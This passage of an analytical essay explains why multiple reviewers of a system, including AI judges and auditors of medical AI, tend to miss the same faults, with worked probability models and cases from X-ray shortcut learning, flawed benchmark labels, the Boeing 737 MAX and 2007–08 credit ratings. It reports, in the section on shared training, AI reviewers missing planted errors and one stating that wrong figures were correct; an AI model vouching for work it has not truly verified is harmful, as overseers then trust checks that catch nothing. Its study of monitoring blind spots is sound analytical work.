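P(both miss) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

A variance can't be negative, so the average chance that two such reviewers both miss a fault is at least p². It equals p² only if every fault is equally hard to find.

Suppose 90% of a system's possible faults are easy to find, with a 5% chance that a reviewer misses each one, and 10% are hard, with a 55% chance. A reviewer's average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 10%. Two reviewers who never communicate will both miss an average of 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%, of the faults. That is more than three times the 1% predicted by multiplying their individual miss rates.

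When one reviewer misses a fault, that is evidence that the fault is hard to find. Before anyone looks, there is a 10% chance that a given fault is a hard one. Once the first reviewer has missed it, that chance rises to 55%, and the second reviewer's chance of missing it rises from 10% to 32.5%. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes the same reasoning for a pair of emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

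Keeping reviewers apart therefore prevents fewer shared misses than people expect. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) points out that people who went to similar schools and use the same reference books can have the same mental blind spots without any contact. Their common background makes θ high for certain faults, which increases its variance and so the chance that two reviewers miss the same fault.

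A low miss rate doesn't guarantee independence either. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which the average program fails on one input in 5,000 and no more than 10% of programmers would get any given input wrong. A majority vote that fails less than once in a billion inputs would take five programs if they failed independently, but this mild variation in difficulty between inputs raises the number to seventeen.

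Majority voting can make a panel more likely to miss a fault than a single reviewer. Suppose 60% of reviewers would miss a fault. A panel of nine that acts only when most members object will miss it 73% of the time. If one objection is enough to stop the system, the panel will miss the fault only 1% of the time, but it will also raise more false alarms.

The theorem is about the average over all the pairs of reviewers one might have picked, so any particular pair could share no misses or miss exactly the same things. The theorem gives a good reason to expect overlap, but a hospital that wants to know how much its own two reviewers overlap has to measure it. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reached a similar view of the whole field: separately designed versions clearly bring some gain, but people disagree on how much, and it is hard to measure in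 a given system.

### Reviewers who find different faults hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both reviewers come from the same pool and work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If reviewers A and B use different methods, each has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

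P(both miss) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the faults that are hard for A to find also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens when the faults that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The two reviewers are then less likely to miss the same fault than they would be if their misses were independent.

The sepsis alert is a good case for this. One way to review it is to run it on thousands of patient records and score it against the discharge codes. Another is to have a doctor reread the full notes of a few hundred patients. The first method is nearly blind to faults in the codes themselves. The second finds those easily, but with so few patients it will overlook some other problems. With invented numbers:

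| Kind of fault | Share of all faults | Missed by the test on coded records | Missed by the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis codes | 10% | 91% | 1% |
| Everything else | 90% | 1% | 11% |
| All faults | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Each method misses 10% of faults, so a buyer couldn't tell them apart by comparing miss rates. But two separate tests on coded records both miss the same 8.3% of faults, so the second test catches few of the faults the first one misses. Two doctors both miss the same 1.1%. A test and a doctor both miss the same 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

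Reviewers can easily differ in ways that don't stop them from missing the same faults. Salako and Strigini note that any two development processes will differ somewhat, and that this alone is no reason to expect few joint failures. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, using two universities didn't help, since every common fault they initially analysed appeared in programs from both. The second method needs to be good at finding the faults the first one misses, and one has to know something about those faults to judge whether it is.

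### The error correlation

Auditors rarely know θ for each fault. It is easier to summarise the overlap in one number, the error correlation ρ, which measures how strongly one reviewer's misses go with another's. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. (It can also be slightly negative, as with the test and the doctor.) If the reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults, then

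P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged. For two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, with ρ = 0.4, it gives 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%. Out of 1,000 faults, 46 get past both reviewers, compared with 10 if their misses were independent. The first reviewer misses 100, and the second catches 54 of those instead of 90. The second reviewer is still useful, but much less so than a 90% detection rate would suggest.

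When both reviewers come from the same pool, ρ equals Var(θ) ÷ (p(1 − p)). In the example with easy and hard faults, it was 0.0225 ÷ 0.09, or 0.25.

A second reviewer can be completely redundant even when ρ is moderate, if the first reviewer is much better. If the first misses 2% of faults and the second misses 10%, including everything the first missed, the second adds nothing. Yet ρ is only about 0.43, because it reaches 1 only when both reviewers miss exactly the same faults, which is impossible if their miss rates differ. It therefore helps to read ρ alongside the miss rates, or simply to count how many of the first reviewer's misses the second caught.

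It would also be a mistake to minimise ρ without considering how many faults each reviewer misses. If two reviewers who each miss 10%, with ρ = 0.25, start comparing notes, they might learn enough from each other that each misses only 5%, but also pick up each other's assumptions, so that ρ rises to 0.5. Their joint misses would still fall, from 3.25% to about 2.6%. Salako and Strigini make this point about programmers, and report that the case against separately written application software for the Boeing 777 was that isolating the teams would hinder communication. Whether reviewers should talk depends on which effect is bigger, and independence rules that simply forbid contact are based on the assumption that it is the rise in ρ.

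### How many reviewers is a panel worth?

The effective number of reviewers is the number of fully independent reviewers who would provide as much information as the correlated reviewers on the actual panel. Ghanem and Al-Bander take the formula from survey sampling, where the same problem arises because ten people from one household give a pollster less information than ten strangers.

To derive it, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and average the scores. For n independent reviewers the variance of that average is p(1 − p) ÷ n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is the size of the independent panel that would have the same variance:

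effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine reviewers with ρ = 0.4 are equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.2, or about 2.1, independent reviewers. A hundred are equivalent to just under 2.5, which is the limit (1 ÷ ρ) for a panel of any size. Studies of AI reviewers have reported similar values. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reported 2.18 for nine AI judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026) reported about 2.6 for 21.

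The effective number measures how precise the panel's average opinion is. It doesn't give the chance that every reviewer misses a fault. For example, if nine reviewers each miss a fault 10% of the time and their effective number is 2.1, raising 0.1 to the power 2.1 gives about 0.8%. The true chance that all nine miss it could be much higher or much lower, depending on whether some faults are undetectable to every reviewer.

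### Common causes and the floor

Engineers who design backup pumps and shutdown systems have worried about this problem since at least the 1970s. They call it common-cause failure, which means that several safeguards fail through one underlying cause, such as a flood that submerges both pumps. The beta-factor model assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that hit all the components at once, and that the rest happen independently.

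Translated to reviewers, some faults are invisible to the whole panel, perhaps because everyone scores against the same wrong labels. Call the share of such faults γ. Each reviewer also misses the other faults independently with some probability q. For a panel of k reviewers,

P(all miss) = γ + (1 − γ)q^k

and β is γ ÷ p, the part of a reviewer's misses that comes from the common cause. As the panel grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but γ stays where it is. That is the floor, and no number of similar reviewers can get below it.

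For reviewers with p = 10% and ρ = 0.4, the model gives γ = 4.3% and q = 6%, so β is about 0.43. Two such reviewers would both miss 4.6% of faults, and nine would all miss 4.3%, so paying for seven more reviews would reduce the hospital's joint misses by only 0.3 percentage points. If the second reviewer also missed 10% of faults but did so independently of the first, the two would both miss only 1%.

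Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a range for β of roughly 0.005 to 0.05, which is expected under the safety standard IEC 61508 for programmable electronics of diverse design. Values in older field data appear higher. Littlewood cites a 1981 study of redundant hardware that had some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. The study's example was a system of three components that works as long as two of them do, and that may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail about 18 times in 1,000 if failures were independent, but only about 5 times with realistic common causes. For AI reviewers, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate from Kohli's panel that β could be as high as 0.46, about nine times the top of the range in the standard.

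Littlewood doubts that β is a fixed property of a design. Extra testing or training may mostly remove individual failures and leave the common ones. If training cut each reviewer's misses from 10% to 6% but left the 4.3% that everyone misses unchanged, β would rise from 0.43 to about 0.71, and a large panel would be no safer than before.

There seems to be no general rule about whether better reviewers overlap more or less in the faults they miss, because the data on programs conflict. Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's set one by one, to imitate a better development process. The benefit of three-way voting fluctuated a lot but mostly grew, from 11-fold with one program removed to 47-fold with nine removed. The NASA data showed roughly the opposite pattern. The benefit was 64-fold under conditions where single programs failed about 6 times in 1,000,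 but only 2-fold where they failed about 4 times in 100,000.

### Why the correlation between pairs does not fix the floor

The calculation above derived the floor from ρ by assuming that the beta-factor model is true. Other models fit the same pairwise data, so measuring ρ between pairs of reviewers is not enough to determine the floor.

Suppose 78% of faults are so obvious that no reviewer ever misses them, and each reviewer independently has a 46% chance of missing each of the other 22%. The miss rate is again 10%, two reviewers again both miss 4.6%, and ρ is again 0.4. Someone who studied the reviewers only two at a time could not tell this panel from the earlier one. But here no fault is certain to be missed by every reviewer, so the share that everyone misses keeps falling toward zero as reviewers are added.

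| Number of reviewers | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if 4.3% of faults defeat everyone | All miss, if 22% of faults are tricky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 4.3% | 0.02% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledged the same problem in their model after another researcher pointed it out. They had estimated a floor of 4.6% from Kohli's panel, but the same miss rate and correlation fit any floor from zero to 4.6%. They now describe 4.6% as an upper bound on the floor.

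*Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) describes a 1986 reliability model by Atwood in which outside shocks come in two kinds. A lethal shock makes every component fail, while a non-lethal shock gives each component the same chance of failing, independently of the others. If reviewers are the components, wrong labels that they all use are a lethal shock, whereas a blurry X-ray is a non-lethal one, because a tenth radiologist might still spot what nine did not. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted in 1985 that a single correlation coefficient could capture how joint failure varies from one input to another.

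If the joint miss rate of similar reviewers can't fall below 4.3%, the hospital should stop hiring them and look for a reviewer who doesn't depend on the same labels. Without that limit, nine similar reviewers together miss 0.02%, and hiring more of them would work very well, though it might be expensive.

Telling the two models apart requires testing panels of three or more reviewers on known faults, for example planted ones. The models' predictions first differ at three reviewers, but a panel that small is a poor test. With 200 planted faults, the first model predicts that about nine will get past all three reviewers and the second predicts about four, a difference small enough for chance to obscure. With nine reviewers, the first model still predicts about nine missed faults, while the second predicts that there will almost certainly be none.

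## What do reviewers share that makes them miss the same things?

A whole panel of reviewers can miss a fault because it is hard to find, or because they all relied on the same flawed material, such as a set of test images or an answer key. The second kind of miss is easier to prevent, because someone can check that material.

### Shared data

Developers normally set aside some of their records before training and test the finished model on those. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training cases, but not one that relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the developer's records but has nothing to do with the disease. The set-aside records come from the same hospitals, so the cue works there too, and anyone else who tests on them will also give the model a higher score for using it.

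In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Indiana University's network. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on Indiana's.

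The model scored 0.931 on the mixed images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The mixture was easier because the hospital was a clue, and a network can identify the hospital from the image. One that the researchers trained to do this was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospital systems.

Ranking X-rays only by hospital should give an AUC of about 0.86 for pneumonia, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the pneumonia-free X-rays came from the NIH. In a random pair with one X-ray of each kind, there is therefore a 73% chance that the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gets all of those pairs right, plus half of the 25% in which both X-rays come from the same hospital, for a total of about 86%.

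The researchers also deliberately varied the pneumonia rates. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the model scored higher on those two hospitals but did not improve on Indiana's data. The evidence is limited because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and in two of the five comparisons the models did about as well at outside hospitals as at the ones they were trained on.

Testing at a hospital that supplied no training data is the obvious remedy, and it catches many faults. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that it doesn't catch them all. The study used a method common early in the pandemic, combining 408 COVID-positive X-rays from journal figures and websites with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any difference between the two sources therefore also distinguished positive images from negative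 ones. The models lost half of their predictive performance on outside images. They had relied partly on the small markers that show which side of the patient is which, and pasting in a marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID.

Some of the shortcuts also worked at the new hospitals. In both collections, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, so relying on positioning also raised the models' scores on the outside test.

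Newer models still show signs of this, though the evidence is mixed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the chest drains that had skewed an earlier model's results also affected MedCLIP, which learned from both X-rays and reports. MedCLIP detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.840 in patients with drains and 0.812 in those without, a much smaller gap than the earlier model's. But another AI model had supplied the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and three of the five "no drain" images inspected had a visible drain, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

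All of these studies, including the earlier one on drains, used the NIH's public collection. The collection is convenient for researchers, but if a developer and an auditor both test on it, the audit adds little to the developer's own testing.

The warning signs are stronger in pathology. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 foundation models. These are large models, trained on images of tissue, that companies adapt into diagnostic tools. All 20 were sensitive to technical differences between laboratories. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that took part, reports that the source hospital could be identified from the models' internal features with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a model classified a clearly malignant sample as normal because the sample came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

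*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model may recognise which hospital an image came from without relying on that information. The review cites an experiment that removed most of the hospital signal from one pathology model's features. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* also found encouraging robustness in some of the seven models it tested, especially after training on a few slides with varied stains. Many current models could therefore use the hospital signal as a shortcut, but an auditor has to test whether a particular product does.

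Benchmarks for language models also have shortcuts. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. By picking up patterns in the wording, it beat the leading image-reading models on the held-out questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Across six other benchmarks, four leading models from 2025 kept an average of 70–80% of their scores without the images. A hospital that reran such a benchmark to check a vendor's claim could reproduce the vendor's score and still not know whether the program can read an X-ray.

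Reviewers can also miss the same faults because they were trained on the same data. FakeFinder, a tool for spotting faked videos, combined several top detectors from a competition with more than 35,000 entries. Brennen reports in *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* that an audit found every labelled fake in the competition's training data was a face swap, which the organisers had not disclosed. Many of the detectors trained on that data missed other kinds of fake, so the combined tool did too. Adding another winner from the same competition would probably have helped very little.

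### Shared labels

In the sepsis example, wrong discharge codes made every reviewer overrate the model. Wrong labels can also make reviewers prefer the wrong model.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teeth have an infection that has damaged the bone around the root. Dentists reading the X-rays label 100 of the 200 as infected, and no healthy teeth. Two programs each detect 160 of the infections and raise a false alarm on 80 of the 800 healthy teeth. Program A's misses are unrelated to the dentists' misses. Program B was trained on dentists' labels, and its misses correlate with theirs (ρ = 0.4).

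| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, among the 100 infections that dentists labelled | 80 | 96 |
| Flags, among the 100 infections that dentists missed | 80 | 64 |
| True detection rate | 80% | 80% |
| Detection rate scored against the dentists | 80% | 96% |
| False-alarm rate scored against the dentists | 17.8% (160 of 900) | 16% (144 of 900) |
| Infections that both the dentists and the program miss | 20 | 36 |

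An auditor who scores by the dentists' labels will count Program A's 80 extra finds as false alarms. Program B looks better on both measures, although the two are equally accurate. As a second reader alongside a dentist, Program B is clearly worse, because 36 infections get past the pair instead of 20. (The rates and the correlation come from a worked example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, and the last row follows from them.)

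According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, a flawed reference usually makes a system look worse than it is if their errors are unrelated, and better than it is if their errors are strongly correlated. Comparisons between systems are often still fairly accurate. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the measured differences between two tests were badly wrong only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. An auditor may therefore rank two programs fairly if both learned from the same sort of labels, even though both scores are too high.

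The problem is common in dentistry. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of programs that look for this infection. In 34 of them, the label was someone's reading of the same image, or its origin was unclear. Only eight used an independent reference. Yet in a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray showed 27% of the infections that tissue samples confirmed, while cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan, showed 89%.

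One commercial product found 92.3% of infections when tested against a consensus reading of the same images, but 47.9% when tested against a blinded cone-beam scan. The two tests may have differed in other ways, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is what one would expect if the program had learned to miss the same infections as dentists.

Wrong labels can also make a model seem less accurate than it is. MedCalc-Bench is a widely used test in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score, such as the risk of a stroke. GPT-4 extracted the facts from the notes, and a program calculated the reference answers from them. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) estimate that at least 27% of the test answers are wrong or impossible to compute. Scoring newer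 models against the original answers understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points.

Physicians who recalculated 50 of the cases agreed with the original answer only 20% of the time. The researchers had picked those cases from the most disputed, so 20% is a poor estimate for the whole benchmark. More worryingly, a model trained on the original answers scored 13.5 points lower on the physicians' cases than one trained on corrected answers. Developers do train models on benchmark answers, so a model can learn an error from a benchmark, and an auditor using the same benchmark will then mark the error as correct.

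### Shared criteria

Even with good data and correct labels, reviewers can all measure too little. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on the agreed test. Luck partly determines which of these models the developer gets.

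In one experiment, 50 image-recognition models were identical except for the random numbers used in training. On the standard test, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images.

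The same happened with ten models for detecting eye disease in diabetics. They performed similarly on the types of camera in their training data but varied more on a type they had never seen. The test had only 287 images from the new camera, but sampling error alone was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). In another experiment, language models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. Their accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their choices and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An auditor who checked only accuracy would not have noticed that some models were more stereotyped than others.

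Underspecification differs from the pneumonia shortcut, which most models trained on that mixture of hospitals would probably learn. Here the models have different faults, and the reviewers miss them all because they use the same measure. If five X-ray programs tie on AUC, and the developers, the regulator and the hospital all check only AUC on familiar scanners, the hospital's choice among the five is effectively random.

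D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the results of a stress test apply only to the trained model that was tested, not to the method that produced it. This complicates the FDA's change control plans, because a model that handled an unfamiliar scanner well last year may no longer do so after retraining.

Reviewers can also agree on a criterion that measures different things in different tests. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared picture-based medical questions from two journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Without the pictures, GPT-5's score fell by 13 points on the NEJM questions but by less than 4 on the JAMA questions. The older GPT-4o's score fell by 30 points on NEJM and 1 on JAMA. A high JAMA score is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret images. Even on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed need the picture,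 GPT-5 got 38% right without it, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Newer models may behave differently, but some of the questions can still be answered without the pictures.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known case of a maker and a certifier relying on the same wrong assumption is the Boeing 737 MAX, which involved conventional software rather than AI. The software, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS worked as specified, but in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor activated it repeatedly. Two airliners crashed and 346 people died.

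Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. In its safety assessment, it assumed that pilots would notice the nose dropping and correct it within seconds, using techniques they already knew. American certification guidance allowed manufacturers to assume this, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepted Boeing's assumption. In their 2019 final report on the first crash, Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong.

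Simulator tests should have revealed this, and the US National Transportation Safety Board explained in 2019 why they didn't. Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the unwanted nose-down movement, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause it. In the real flights, that failure also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings while the crews were trying to work out what was wrong. These additional alerts made the assumption doubtful, but the tests didn't include them.

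Boeing and the FAA shared a blind spot, but the FAA also lacked information that Boeing had. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, when the guidance assumed about four, and that Boeing had not told the FAA. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled FAA staff about MCAS. Even without Boeing's data, the FAA could have questioned the four-second assumption and asked for a simulator test with all the alarms on.

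Reviews of medical AI rest on a similar assumption when the developer, the regulator and the hospital all count on a radiologist to catch whatever the program misses.

### Shared tools and training

Auditors increasingly use ready-made evaluation software, which can have bugs. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) found more than 20 errors in the calculators behind the medical-score benchmark, from wrong formulas to code that failed when it ran. These were in addition to the mistakes in reading the notes. Matching results from ten laboratories would not have exposed the calculator errors, because all ten would have used the same calculators.

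Professional training can have a similar effect. Brennen observes that organisations often leave audits to data scientists, who tend to be well disposed towards AI and may settle for consensus if their backgrounds are too alike. Brennen's team at IQT Labs, an American technology group, included lawyers, designers and hardware specialists. When the team audited a tool that photographs and labels aircraft, a member who knew hardware helped devise attacks using fake GPS signals. This is one team's account of its own work, with no comparison group, but it is plausible that a team of only data scientists wouldn't have thought of these attacks.

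AI reviewers also have gaps in their training, and models from different companies can have the same gaps. Zietsman (2026) planted one error in each of five short programs, each error breaking a rule from a particular trade. Four AI reviewers checked every program five times without being given the rules. One program broke a medical coding rule that the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, can't be coded as the patient's main diagnosis. The reviewers missed this in all 20 reviews. Another program swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Three of the four reviewers missed this every time, and one of them, Claude, wrote in all five of its reviews that the swapped figures were correct.

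### The case for common standards

Auditors don't all need to use different methods. Zietsman also wrote a test for each of the five rules, and these tests caught all five errors. The comparison was unfair because Zietsman knew where the errors were, and real specifications never target errors so precisely. But once a rule is written down, a reviewer can check it without having learned it at school or in training. The long lists in UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous vehicles, work in the same way.

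Common standards also make results comparable. Alkhattab and Bokhary mention an earlier review of dental AI whose 34 studies differed too much to combine. A hospital also has difficulty comparing two products if each vendor picks its own test.

A third benefit is that a correction to a shared test reaches everyone who uses it. The makers of MedCalc-Bench have released updated versions. BIFOLD reports that developers of new pathology models now publish their scores on the benchmark that exposed the hospital signal, and that the company Aignostics designed its latest model partly to address the problem. Aignostics helped create the benchmark, so it has an interest in the score. However, developers may fix what the benchmark measures and overlook other differences between hospitals.

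How much a common checklist helps depends on how many auditors there are. Suppose a product has 100 faults, and a checklist covers 80 of them. An auditor without the checklist finds any given fault 70% of the time. An auditor with it finds 95% of the listed faults but, being busy with the list, only 10% of the others. If the auditors' misses are independent, these are the numbers of faults that at least one of them finds:

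| Auditors | Without the checklist | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 78 |
| 2 | 91 | 84 |
| 5 | nearly 100 | 88 |

The numbers are invented, and the column for audits without the checklist is too optimistic, because auditors working without one also tend to miss the same difficult faults. Still, a regulator that can pay for only one audit should probably require the checklist. If it can pay for five and requires every auditor to follow the checklist in this way, the last four audits together find only ten more faults.

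## What happens to several layers of review when conditions change?

Reviewers can make almost independent mistakes for years and then all fail in the same week, because how much their mistakes overlap depends partly on the conditions they work in. People usually measure this overlap in ordinary conditions.

### A model with two states

Suppose several reviewers check a system for faults. In normal conditions, which cover 95% of cases, each reviewer misses 2% of faults. In changed conditions, which cover the other 5%, each misses 60%, perhaps because they all learned the job on ordinary cases. Within each set of conditions, the reviewers' misses are independent.

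One reviewer's overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 4.9%. The rate at which two reviewers both miss a fault is the weighted average of the squared miss rates in each state, as with easy and hard faults. That is 0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.60², or 1.84%. For three reviewers, the rates are cubed before averaging.

| | Normal conditions | Changed conditions | All cases | All cases, if misses were independent |
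|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer misses | 2% | 60% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Two both miss | 0.04% | 36% | 1.84% | 0.24% |
| Three all miss | 0.0008% | 21.6% | 1.08% | 0.012% |

Nearly eight times as many faults get past two reviewers as would if the reviewers erred independently. For three reviewers, the ratio is about 90. About 98% of the faults that both reviewers miss in a two-reviewer system come from the 5% of cases where conditions have changed.

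Suppose a hospital measures how often two reviewers miss the same faults by planting 1,000 faults in ordinary cases. Each reviewer misses about 20, so if their errors are independent, both should miss the same fault 0.4 times on average. The hospital will probably find zero or one joint miss and conclude that the error correlation is about zero. That is correct for the cases it tested, but the correlation over all cases is 0.34.

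A study done entirely in changed conditions would also find no correlation. Each reviewer would miss 600 of the 1,000 faults and both would miss the same 360, as multiplying their miss rates predicts. The correlation appears only in a study that includes both states.

Collecting more cases may not help a study capture unusual conditions. If one patient in 20 is unusual, a random sample of 200 patients will include about ten unusual ones. But if one year in 20 is unusual, a one-year study has a 95% chance of including no unusual cases, however many patients it covers. The same problem applies to pandemics, housing crashes and citywide power cuts, which affect many cases at once.

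Hiring more of the same reviewers is expensive, because in changed conditions it takes eight of them to do as well as one does normally. A better second reviewer might be someone who misses 10% of faults in both normal and changed conditions. That reviewer is worse on average, but the pair would miss 0.49% of faults, compared with 1.84% for two of the same reviewers.

The model is also fairly optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers still err independently after conditions change. If they all relied on an assumption that was no longer true, they might miss the same 60% of faults, and any panel would then miss at least 3% of faults overall.

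### Credit ratings in 2007–08

The best-documented case of several reviewers failing together involves older statistical models rather than AI. Before 2007, banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on each pool in layers called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it are worthless.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the idea with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. The senior tranche fails only if both bonds default, which has a 1% chance of happening if defaults are independent and a 10% chance if the bonds always default together. The same calculation applies to two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults.

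The safety of a senior tranche therefore depended on a correct estimate of how often loans default together. Banks made this problem worse by pooling middle tranches from many deals and slicing them again. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default within five years. A middle tranche from the second round of slicing earned AAA, the highest rating. If the true chance of default was 7.5%, the same tranche deserved only BBB−, the lowest investment grade. At 10%, it lost half its expected payoff.

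Investors relied on three rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, to judge these risks. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, studied 30,499 tranches, 86% of which had ratings from two or three agencies. S&P and Fitch gave the same rating to 81% of the tranches they both rated, and the correlations between the agencies' ratings were between 0.96 and 0.98. An investor therefore rarely learned much from a second rating. These correlations don't measure whether the agencies' errors were correlated, since three agencies that were always right would also agree perfectly.

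Then house prices fell across the United States. In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, nearly a third of which had been AAA. The average cut was about five notches on the rating scale, compared with 1.8 for corporate bonds in the 2001–02 recession.

The agencies had made similar assumptions. According to Coval and colleagues, all three used rating software based on versions of the copula model, which in its popular form uses a simple correlation setting to describe how defaults cluster. Large-scale subprime lending was recent, so the agencies had little history to learn from and extrapolated from good years.

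The rating agencies' methods differed somewhat. Moody's focused on expected losses and S&P on the chance of default. For securities backed by company debt, S&P also assumed that defaults in different industries were unrelated. But these differences gave little protection, because the agencies' models all failed to allow properly for house prices falling everywhere at once.

Benmelech and Dlugosz also checked whether tranches with more raters did better. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 12.8% of tranches with one rater, 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three. This is probably because issuers sought more ratings for securities that were harder to value. Once the researchers adjusted for the type of security and its year of issue, tranches with one rater were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three, while tranches with two did about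 as well as those with three. Among AAA tranches, those with three raters did slightly better than those with two. So a second reviewer probably helped, and a third probably helped much less.

One check that did work was a customer's question, which required no access to Fitch's code or data. In March 2007, an employee of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch on a conference call what would happen if house prices stopped rising. Fitch's staff replied that their model would start to break down. They said it would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period, and that the damage might reach AA or even AAA tranches. First Pacific's chief executive described the call in a speech that June.

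Incentives may explain some of the failures, because issuers paid for the ratings and could shop for the most lenient agency. The poor record of tranches with a single rater fits this explanation, but these were only about 6% of the sample. Shopping for a single lenient rating can't explain why so many tranches with two or three ratings failed.

Other evidence that incentives contributed is harder to dismiss. Coval and colleagues quote an analyst at one agency who complained in 2007 that its model missed half of a deal's risk, and that the deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Fitch's staff also knew exactly what conditions would make their model fail. Some of the people involved therefore knew about the problem, though they may have thought a national fall in prices very unlikely.

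Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that competition may have pushed each agency towards a model that produced high ratings cheaply. This seems the most plausible account. It makes incentives and shared assumptions compatible explanations, because incentives can lead reviewers to adopt the same convenient assumption.

A lack of monitoring explains less of the failure. The rating agencies had seen a wave of downgrades in 2002 and 2003, when many pools of high-yield bonds did badly in a recession. Moody's also noticed that pools were filling up with mortgage securities, and changed its model in 2004. A former practitioner's rough calculation suggests that the new assumptions were more relaxed than the old ones, so Moody's may have drawn the wrong conclusion even though it was watching the right thing.

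### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

The AI cases are less well measured. The best one is Epic's sepsis model. Tests from before 2020 could not have included COVID patients, and even the later outside validation at Michigan used hospital stays from before the pandemic.

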